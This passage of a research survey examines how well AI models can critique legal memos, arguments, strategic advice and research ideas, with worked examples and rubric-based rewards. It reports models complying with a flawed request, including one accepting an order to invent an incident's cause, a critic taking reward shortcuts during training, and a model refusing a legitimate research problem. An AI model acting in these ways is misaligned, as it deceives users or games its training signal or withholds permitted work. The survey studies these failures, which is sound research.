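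The trees also contain only issues that the judgment addresses. If neither side noticed that a different state's law applied, the issue won't appear, and a critic that raises it gets no credit. Yet finding an argument everyone else missed is one of the most useful things a critic could do. PLawBench's checklists can include issues no court discussed, but only if the experts thought of them.

LEGIT also makes the task easier than real legal work by taking the facts from the judgment, which is written after the court has heard the evidence and decided which events matter. The employer's lawyer has to advise before that, when the engineer may deny having seen any secret designs.

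Lee and colleagues excluded decisions the law leaves to the judge, such as choosing a prison sentence between six months and two years. They also didn't score citations, because several cases may support the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that supported one rule about debtors, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. A critic that compared a memo's citations with the court's would mark many valid citations as errors.

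### If the law has no single right answer

These exclusions support a broader objection that legal work has no correct answer against which to judge a critique. Lawyers on opposite sides can both write competent memos, and judges dissent from each other. Shi and colleagues accept that legal reasoning seldom has one correct answer, so they put more weight on sound analysis than on the conclusion.

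But lawyers can disagree about who should win and still agree that a memo misquotes a case. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had law students sort errors in 480 AI-written explanations of Vietnamese statutes into nine types, such as leaving out an exception or misinterpreting a term. Together with the other studies, this suggests that agreement depends heavily on the question:

| Study | What the graders decided | How far they agreed |
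|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Whether an answer covers an issue and matches the court's conclusion | 0.87 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
| Le | Which types of error an explanation contains | 0.72 (same scale, different formula) |
| Verma | Whether a citation supports a claim | All three analysts agreed on 17 of 20 |
| Nagl and colleagues | What grade a solution deserves | Highest and lowest grades 23.9 points apart out of 100 |

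The studies used different legal systems, tasks and measures, so only the broad pattern across them is informative. The highest figure should also be read cautiously because the Korean lawyers were comparing answers with a court's judgment. They could agree on what the court had decided without agreeing that it was right.

Le's results show that an overall mark can hide specific faults. The students gave Claude 3 Opus the highest average for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5, but also found 196 errors in its explanations, including 41 misinterpretations. They rated Grok-1 lower on accuracy, at 4.39, but found only 89 errors. Both models are old, but anyone who relies on a single score could still miss such faults.

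Lawyers can agree on some serious faults. Citing a repealed statute in a memo is wrong whichever side the author is on, and so is filing a claim for a client who has no right to sue. Shi and colleagues found both faults in the work of leading models. Applying the wrong state's law is usually as clear an error, unless the courts disagree about which state's law governs.

Missed issues are harder to judge, because no memo can discuss everything. It is clearly a fault to leave out a recent statute that bans non-compete clauses, but leaving out a weak argument about the wording of the clause may be good judgement. A critic that reports that omission adds to the lawyer's work.

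A critic of the employer's memo could quote the opinion in *Brandt* to show that the case concerned a sales director with a customer list. It couldn't show that a judge would treat an engineer differently, but it could warn that the engineer's lawyer will probably make that argument and that the memo has no reply.

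## Can a model judge how good an argument is?

Lawyers can settle part of a dispute by reading a statute, but an argument about what a town should do may have nothing comparable behind it. Two people can accept all its facts and still disagree about whether it is a good argument, partly because "good" has several meanings. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed theories of argument since Aristotle and grouped their criteria under three main qualities:

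- An argument is cogent if its premises are believable, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept it.
- It is effective if it persuades its audience, which may depend on clear language, emotion and the speaker's credibility as well as on reasons.
- It is reasonable if it helps settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

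Suppose someone says this at a public meeting full of parents:

> The council should close Market Street to cars. When Eastford closed its main street, shop sales rose 8% in a year. Anyone who has pushed a pram through the rush-hour traffic here knows we can't go on like this. The shopkeepers who object are just afraid of change.

The shopkeepers had actually written to the council that delivery vans would no longer be able to reach them. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the speech might score:

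| Quality | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 2 | The Eastford figure is relevant, but one town is thin evidence |
| Effectiveness | 3 | Most parents in the room recognise the problem with the pram |
| Reasonableness | 1 | The speaker insults the shopkeepers instead of answering them |

Adding sales figures from ten more towns would raise the first score but might bore the audience. Promising to let vans in before 10 a.m. would raise the third score without adding any evidence about sales.

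### How far people agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Like kappa, α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose raters pick the better of two arguments and choose each option half the time. Chance alone would make two raters disagree on 50% of pairs. If they disagree on 30%, α is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40.

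Wachsmuth and colleagues had three people score 304 short arguments from online debates. The two who agreed most had an agreement of 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.50 for reasonableness. At least two of the three gave the same score to more than 90% of the arguments on each main quality, but three people choosing scores from 1 to 3 at random would do so 78% of the time. In an earlier trial with simpler guidelines, seven of the researchers scored 20 comments, and their agreement didn't exceed 0.22 on any quality.

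The raters' scores for the three qualities were also correlated, at 0.75 to 0.81. Arguments that are good in one way may usually be good in the others, or the raters may have let a general impression influence every score. Either way, such data are a weak test of whether a judge can tell the qualities apart.

Experts also disagree about which arguments are better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read pairs of legal arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

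### How models compare with human raters

Choosing between two arguments is easier than giving each one a score. Researchers can turn many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength so that

chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength).

An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.

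Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used this method in May 2026 to compare 12 open models with people. They took 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments. A crowdworker had already picked the better argument in each pair, or called a tie, for each of the three qualities. The table shows how often the best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer:

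| Judge | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.6% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 48.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Llama-70B | 53.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% |

The model beat a judge that never reads the arguments by 5 to 7 points. It did better at ranking, where its order correlated with the human order at 0.48, compared with 0.12 for always giving the most common answer. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. Kappa is corrected for chance, so random choice should score near zero, but it scored 0.29 by the same calculation.

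Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows whether 53% is far below what a second person would have scored. Newer models may well do better, but this data can't show when they have reached human level.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each already rated by fifteen people. Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. One gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points below the human average. Five of the best judge models also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert debaters, a result that no human ratings confirm. In the legal study, judge models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither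 expert put them last.

The most direct test of a critic is whether it can tell a good objection from a bad one. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety and rated them by hand. They argue that people can agree on whether an objection to a moral theory works even if they will never agree on whether the theory is true.

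One position in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what she believes, and someone who rejects all her moral views could accept it. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise, and the experts gave that one 0.95 to 1.

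Cooper and colleagues then measured how often models put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the main human rater saw a larger difference. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, less than half the 0.173 for random ratings. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that models learn such reasoning on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Even GPT-5 may be worse at judging critiques than its result suggests, because models wrote many of the weak critiques and the researchers wrote many of the strong ones, so a model could lower its error by recognising the style.

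### Twenty-two debaters, ranked twice

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) compared winning a debate under formal rules with seeming persuasive to readers. The debaters were 13 computer-science students and three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model argued alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could also look up examples of arguments, making nine set-ups in all. The debaters held 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

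Under the formal rules, one debater opens with a claim and the other opposes it. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a neutral question, conceding or retracting. The system tracks what each debater is committed to. A debater loses by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Long debates without a winner count as draws.

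For the second ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates. Seven people judged each pair, choosing the more persuasive speaker or rating the two equal. Their agreement score was only 0.188, which is equivalent to two raters agreeing about 59% of the time if they had just two options and used them equally often.

The two rankings matched only partly, with an α of 0.41 between them. Some debaters moved a long way:

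| Debater | Place by readers' preference | Place by formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with look-up | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with look-up | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Readers ranked all nine model set-ups above all 13 students. The formal rules also favoured the models, though less strongly, and this is the only reason the two rankings are similar. Among the students alone, the two rankings put 39 of the 78 pairs in opposite orders, the average for unrelated rankings. Among the models, they put 22 of 36 pairs in opposite orders.

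Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. The models did worse under the formal rules, but their average place was still 8th, compared with 14th for the students. The formal result also measures who conceded rather than whose premises supported their conclusion. Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded, so one that refused to concede had an advantage. Each student had only a few debates, so luck could also have moved people several places. The experiment is good evidence that persuading readers and winning under rules are different skills, but weaker evidence about how logically the models argue.

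### Noise or different standards?

Raters may disagree because they skim, get tired or guess when two arguments are close. More raters would average out this kind of noise. If α is treated as the correlation between two raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters, meaning how well it would correlate with the average from another group of the same size:

reliability = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

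With α at 0.188, the reliability is:

| Raters per item | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

The debate rankings were stable. Rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each agreed with the overall ranking at 0.92 or higher, although each group's judgements counted towards that overall ranking.

But a stable average doesn't prove that the disagreement is noise. Suppose 60% of readers care most about evidence, 40% care most about fairness to opponents, and no reader's priority ever changes. Every large sample will produce the same ranking, yet two readers picked at random will apply different standards 48% of the time.

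Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help separate the explanations. Noisy raters would contradict themselves more often than raters with firm but different standards. Robinson and colleagues couldn't test this because each reader made only three comparisons.

Another test is whether anyone can predict which arguments will divide people. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict when four annotators would see different values behind an argument. For example, one annotator linked the argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas to equal opportunity for all, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The best model scored 0.80 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. If the disagreements came from careless mistakes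 spread evenly over the arguments, they would not be this predictable. However, they may also be predictable because unclear arguments lead people to guess, and the annotators were identifying values rather than judging quality.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier analyses which found that annotators disagree more often because of ambiguity and context than because of carelessness. In the paper's own tests, models were poor at predicting how much people would disagree about the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23 at best. Models trained on problems with one right answer did worse than their ordinary counterparts on the items that divided people most. In a sample of cases, their predictions usually rested on the assumption that everyone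 would apply the guidelines in the same way.

Raters also disagree when one of them overlooks something. When ratings in Cooper and colleagues' study differed widely, the raters discussed them and sometimes found that one had missed a possible reading of the text. Discussion can correct such a mistake, whereas adding more raters would only outvote it. The evidence suggests that noise, different standards and oversights all contribute to disagreement, but none of these studies measured how much each contributes.

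### Using ratings to train or score a critic

If raters' disagreement is mostly noise, developers can still train a critic on their ratings, because errors tend to cancel out across thousands of single ratings. But as with fact-checkers' ratings, a critic scored against one person's verdicts would lose points unfairly.

If people have different standards, collecting more ratings only measures the majority's standard more precisely. In the 60/40 example, a critic trained on the average would learn to flag weak evidence and ignore unfairness to opponents, which 40% of readers care about most. Developers could instead tell the critic which standard to apply and score it against raters who share that standard, or have it report that readers are likely to disagree.

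Repeated ratings from one model can't replace ratings from many people. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) had GPT-4o rate the strength of arguments that company managers made to investors. Three runs agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90), but the ratings matched the human labels only 51% of the time.

Developers also should not reward a critic just for persuading readers, because readers' preferences in the debate study were a poor predictor of who would win under the rules.

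### What a critic can still check

Several faults in the Market Street speech don't depend on anyone's rating. For example, the speaker misrepresented the shopkeepers, and a critic can show this by quoting their letter about delivery vans.

The speech also relies on an unstated premise, that Market Street is enough like Eastford's main street for sales to respond in the same way. A critic can test whether the argument needs this premise by supposing it false. If most shops on Market Street sell furniture that customers take home by car, the 8% rise in Eastford is weak evidence about their sales. Cooper and colleagues adapted a few items from the American law school admission test, which asks test-takers to identify an argument's assumption and has an answer key. People may still disagree about how similar the two streets need to be.

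Finding a contradiction requires no outside evidence. If the speaker had said ten minutes earlier that hardly anyone drives down Market Street, the complaint about rush-hour traffic would conflict with that statement. The debate system's list of commitments is useful for finding such conflicts, though the system depends on a language model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A critic can also check whether an argument answers a particular objection. In the collection from online debates, most raters gave 231 of the 304 arguments the lowest score for answering foreseeable objections. A critic that reported only "ignores counterarguments" would therefore be right most of the time but help almost nobody. Naming the specific objection, such as the problem with the vans, would be more useful.

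How much a confirmed fault weakens an argument is still a matter of judgement, but narrow questions may help people agree. Four of Cooper and colleagues' raters assessed the objection that approval voting, a system in which people can vote for several candidates, still requires voters to think tactically. All four rated the objection almost perfectly correct (0.96 to 1). Their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the rater who found it strongest also thought it attacked a fairly minor point, and the overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35.

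## Can a model criticise strategic advice before the outcome is known?

Strategic advice recommends a large choice that is hard to reverse, such as entering a market or buying a company. A critic can check it for contradictions and unanswered objections, as with any argument. But the people receiving the advice mainly want to know whether it will work, and that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

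Suppose an adviser tells a company that makes coffee machines:

> Enter the market next door. People there buy 200,000 machines a year, and you can have a tenth of the market within three years. The largest seller won't cut its prices. Growth is worth more to you than a safe profit at home.

The company will wait about three years for a single result, which will depend partly on luck, such as changes in exchange rates, and partly on how the largest seller responds. If the company enters the market, nobody will see what it would have earned by staying out.

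### A good result from bad advice

Suppose entering earns $10 million if the largest seller keeps its prices and loses $8 million if it cuts them. If a price cut is 70% likely, the average result in millions of dollars is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 3 − 5.6 = −2.6.

Entering is a bad bet, yet it will make $10 million three times in ten, and the adviser will then look wise.

A long record would separate good advisers from lucky ones. Suppose the company thinks its adviser is equally likely to be good, with recommendations that succeed 60% of the time, or poor, with recommendations that succeed 40% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. One success raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to only 60%. To be 95% sure, the company needs to see eight more successes than failures, which takes a good adviser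 40 decisions on average. At one decision every two years, that is 80 years. Scoring a critic by whether the plans it criticised went on to fail would take similarly long.

### Taking the recommendation apart

Parts of the advice can be tested well before the outcome is known. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) distinguishes between the facts in a request, the model's own assumptions, the buyer's firm requirements and the buyer's preferences. In its example, a parent wants a car that seats six and costs at most $20,000. Recommending a five-seater is an error, but choosing one suitable minivan over another may be a reasonable trade-off.

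The market-entry advice divides in a similar way:

| Part of the advice | Kind | What a critic can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People buy 200,000 machines a year | Fact | Trade figures | Whether the figures count the same kind of machine |
| A tenth of the market within three years | Forecast | How earlier newcomers did, and whether the factory can make 20,000 more machines | What this company will sell |
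| The largest seller won't cut its prices | Assumption about a rival | How it treated earlier newcomers, and whether the plan survives a cut | What it will do this time |
| Growth is worth more than a safe profit | Value choice | Whether the owners have said otherwise | How much risk they should accept |

A critic can't find out what the largest seller will do, but it can work out how much depends on it. If *p* is the chance of a price cut, entering pays on average only when

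10(1 − *p*) − 8*p* > 0, or *p* < 56%.

The company can then debate whether the chance of a price cut is above or below 56%, which is a narrower question than whether the plan is too risky.

Even the factual part of advice can be hard to check. Hallak and colleagues audited 3,129 answers from seven models to people who wanted a car with a particular drivetrain or transmission. Using official records and manufacturers' specifications, they confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 did not. They could settle only an eighth of the answers, mainly because it was hard to identify the exact version of a car and find evidence for the right country.

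### Sixteen managers and a judge model

If no outcome is available, researchers can ask experts to judge the advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (March 2026) had 16 practising managers rate AI-written recommendations for ten business decisions. The managers scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 on whether it respected the stated constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it was justified and how easily someone could act on it.

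The average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.158. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. But an average of 16 people is steadier than one person's ratings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters whose scores vary equally, one rater's correlation with the average of *n* others is about

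*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.158 and *n* at 15, this gives 0.34, so the judge followed the group about twice as closely as a typical manager did, rather than four or five times.

The managers may also have disagreed less than 0.158 suggests. They rated nearly everything highly, averaging 4.58 out of 5, so the correlations depended on small differences between high scores. The judge averaged 3.53, and the gap was largest on the stated constraints, where the managers gave 4.66 and the judge 3.20. Correlations don't measure this gap in average scores. Checking each recommendation against its constraints could settle part of the disagreement.

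A judge that matches the managers' average can still be wrong, because averaging keeps any mistake the managers share. Suppose all 16 managers have read that the largest seller is too deep in debt to fight a price war, but the seller has since repaid its debt. A model that learned from the same articles will repeat the managers' mistake, and a critic that finds out about the repayment will be right but disagree with all of them.

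The study also shows why a practical tone is poor evidence of good advice. The model had to guess at three vague or conflicting elements in each task, such as an undefined demand for "broad market adoption". When management experts clarified these, the judge's average score for respecting constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but its score for how easily someone could act on the advice didn't change significantly.

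Models were fairly good at spotting these gaps when asked, though the task was easier than it sounds. Four models had to name which three of four types of ambiguity each task contained, and 83% to 96% of their choices were right. Random choices would have been right 75% of the time.

### When the request itself is flawed

A critic of strategy often has to tell the person who asked for help that their idea is bad. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user says, makes this harder. Ozturk Birim and colleagues put three flawed instructions into business tasks. One defined "broad market adoption" for a product meant to relieve global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Another was to move half of a company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. The third was to invent a cause for an incident so that a report would be ready on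 time.

| Flaw | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdly low goal | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Conflicting targets | Noticed, but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Order to deceive | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table has only one scenario for each flaw, so it can't rank the four models reliably, and all of them date from 2025. Three accepted the absurd goal, which broke no rule of arithmetic or ethics that might have alerted them. Many bad strategies break no such rule. Even the conflicting targets, which the researchers call mathematically impossible, would only be very hard to meet if new customers could replace those who switched to tubes.

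### Problems that nobody has mentioned

In other cases, the request doesn't state the main problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, April 2026) contains 223 professional tasks, most based on real incidents, in which the obvious approach tends to lead to a bad result. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company but demands 60 days of exclusive talks and an answer within 48 hours. Models tended to calculate the company's standalone value. According to the experts' answer, the terms are also evidence of what the company is worth, because a buyer who stops it from seeking other offers probably thinks it is worth more than the price offered.

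In another task, a company plans to raise its prices in 60 days and needs an email to tell its customers. Every model wrote a professional email, but none warned that customers would stock up at the old price, that salespeople would rush through renewals to earn commission, or that competitors would show the email to the company's customers. Maloo calls this tendency to ignore other people's interests the "cooperative default".

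An answer passed only if it met all of the task's mandatory criteria, usually five. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks, and the eight leading models together passed about half. When Opus failed, it still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness, so a failed answer could look like careful work.

The low pass rate partly reflects the strict scoring. If the five criteria were independent, a model that met each one 77.5% of the time would pass only 28% of tasks (0.775⁵ ≈ 0.28). Maloo tested no human professionals and used a single judge model. The answer key can also be disputed. For example, a buyer might set a short deadline because its own financing is about to expire.

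KWBench may also underestimate models as critics, because it tested them on doing the work rather than finding fault with it. Asking a model what is wrong with a plan hints that something might be. Maloo reports that models can explain ideas such as misaligned incentives when asked directly, but didn't repeat the tasks with hints. Doing so would show whether models fail to notice these problems or can't solve them.

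### Grading the basis of a recommendation

A company can also test how easily a model's recommendation changes. In September 2026, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, proposed grading a recommendation by the range of circumstances in which it holds. Their method covers choices between two options. Applied to the coffee-machine company, it might look like this:

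| Test | Example | Grade if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask ten more times whether to enter or stay at home | No warrant |
| Reword it | Put "stay at home" first | No warrant |
| Narrow it | Add that the largest seller will cut its prices | Conditional warrant |
| Widen it | Ask about makers of other kitchen appliances | Basic warrant |

The first test that changes the recommendation sets the grade. If none of the four changes it, the grade is "strong warrant". The third test is probably the most useful for strategy, because if it changes the recommendation, the company knows which condition to investigate.

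Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday and professional choices, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for the strongest of seven models to 81 for one of the weakest. A model's stated confidence was sometimes a poor guide to whether it would keep its answer. Two models rated their confidence at 100% on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when asked again and when the question was reworded.

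People tended to agree more on choices where a model's recommendation got a higher grade. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the models and weaker for the seventh. On 40 further questions that experts had graded in advance, models matched the exact grade 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random grading.

This is evidence about consensus, so it has the same weakness as the managers' average. A model that is consistently wrong about price wars will give the same bad advice in every version of the question and still score highly. The method is better at exposing poorly supported advice than at showing that advice is sound.

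### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasting contests can be checked against outcomes, and they include many questions, so luck matters less. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares professional forecasters with AI programs called bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

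In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that in 2025 he thought AI was not close to human performance at forecasting. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when a bot was leading another contest, the Metaculus Cup, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

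A critic could use this skill on the market-entry plan. It could estimate the chance that the largest seller will cut its prices by 10% before next summer and compare it with the 56% at which entering stops being profitable. The company would also know by next summer whether the cut had happened, long before the three years were up.

But the company wants to know what its own choice will cause, which is a different kind of question. Alexander describes tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as "if X happens, how likely is Y?" Experts told him that AI was probably still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions.

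Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the company. Suppose demand next door is equally likely to be strong or weak. Entry succeeds 70% of the time when demand is strong and 20% when it is weak. A forecaster expects the company to do some research first, and to enter 80% of the time if demand is strong and 20% if it is weak. Among the cases where the company enters, demand is strong 80% of the time, so the forecast is

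0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

If the company reads this forecast and enters without doing the research, its chance is only

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

The forecast was higher because a decision to enter would have signalled strong demand. Alexander suggests separating cause from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and changing only the choice within each. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI.

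The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test forecasts of a decision's effects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which nobody can do with a company. They can use this to test whether AI handles causal questions worse than ordinary forecasting questions, though real markets are harder to predict than the game.

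### Ideas that a computer can try

Machine-learning research is closer to the game than to business, because researchers can try an idea and compare the result with what they had before. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (October 2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it, make it worse or make no difference. They collected about 28,000 proposals and ran the programs to find out what effect each change had.

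The two critics were trained first on critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro that matched the results, and then with rewards for correct verdicts. They were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. Both critics had to compare the old and new programs on a list of criteria before giving a verdict. When the researchers let the smaller critic reason freely instead, it began taking shortcuts during the reward stage, and its accuracy fell to 40.3%.

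Better predictions led to only moderately better programs. In one experiment, an AI agent proposed 16 changes at a time and tested only the one the critic ranked highest. The average benchmark score was 41.5 with the smaller critic and 38.8 without one. The largest gain was on language-model tasks, but training the model as a critic can't explain that gain, because the same model did just as well on those tasks before the training.

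*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a longer chain of decisions. Models and 24 human experts each worked on AI research problems by choosing experiments and interpreting the results, while a coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Across the other seven, the best expert on each problem typically needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

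This is good evidence that a model can plan well when it gets regular feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. A model that picks a poor experiment can learn from it and try another, but the coffee-machine company can't enter the same market twenty times. It could sell in one city first to test demand there. But the largest seller might ignore a newcomer in one city and still cut prices when the company expands nationwide.

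### Trials with many companies

Researchers could test AI critiques of business advice in a field trial, even though they can't know how any particular company would have done without a critique. They would give critiques to a random half of a large group of companies and compare the two halves a year later. Luck and rivals' moves would affect both halves about equally, so a large enough difference would show that the critiques helped or harmed on average.

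The group would have to be very large. If companies' profits typically differ from the average by 80% of that average, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 1,000 companies in each half, although records of earlier profits would reduce the number. Researchers might find enough small shops that are deciding on prices or opening hours. But few companies are deciding at the same time whether to enter the same market, and those that entered it would change one another's results.

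## What can take the place of a test?

Anyone who wants to train or score a model on legal memos or business plans needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones without a test or an early outcome. Planted errors help measure a critic, but they don't help judge an ordinary memo. Researchers have also tried grading answers against a list of criteria, comparing a model's critique with a person's, and looking for contradictions between a model's own answers.

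### Turning criteria into a score

A rubric replaces the question "is this a good answer?" with narrower ones, as marking schemes do for proofs and issue trees do for court judgments. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then decided which criteria an answer met. In one version of the method,

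reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the study's weights to five criteria adapted from its rubric. Invented answer A recommends all 780 at once. Invented answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

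| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Says that the acidity is severe (optional) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Warns about correcting it too quickly (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

A gets 33% and B gets 67%. Training on these rewards would push a model towards B, but A still earns a third of the marks despite its potentially harmful dose.

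Fixed weights worked less well than letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared several versions of this second method on HealthBench, a medical test that itself uses rubrics written by physicians:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
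| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric helped even when its author had no reference answer, but expert knowledge made the rubric better. The main weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Rubric training also raised scores by up to 7% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test graded against an answer key.

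### Checking some criteria with a program

Even an open-ended task usually has some requirements that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these from the other requirements when training a model to answer questions about images. Suppose a question shows a railway timetable, and one criterion is that the answer gives the departure time as 14:35. A language model copies the time from the answer without knowing the correct one, and a program checks whether it is 14:35. A judge model handles criteria that require understanding, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference. Neither model sees the image, so neither can use it to fill in something the answer left out.

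In this system, an answer that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Answer A would score zero for its overdose, but so would answer B, because the rubric also labels the formula essential. The rule stops good style from making up for a serious error, but it makes a badly chosen label much more harmful.

The method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary training on checkable answers, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues also report that it gave less undeserved credit to failed answers.

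Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, let the judge gather evidence itself. It can write and run short Python programs to count words, look for forbidden terms or check a format. Their rubrics separate hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100:

score = number of hard rules met + average score on principles / 101.

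An answer that meets three rules and averages 40 on principles scores 3.40, while one that meets two rules and averages 100 scores 2.99, so a high average on principles can't make up for a broken rule.

A judge model with 4 billion parameters predicted people's preferences better on average than rubric-based judges twice its size. Its lead was clearest on following instructions, where a program can check many of the requirements. For a legal memo, a program could confirm that the memo meets the word limit, but not that it answers the client's question.

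### What the author of a rubric left out

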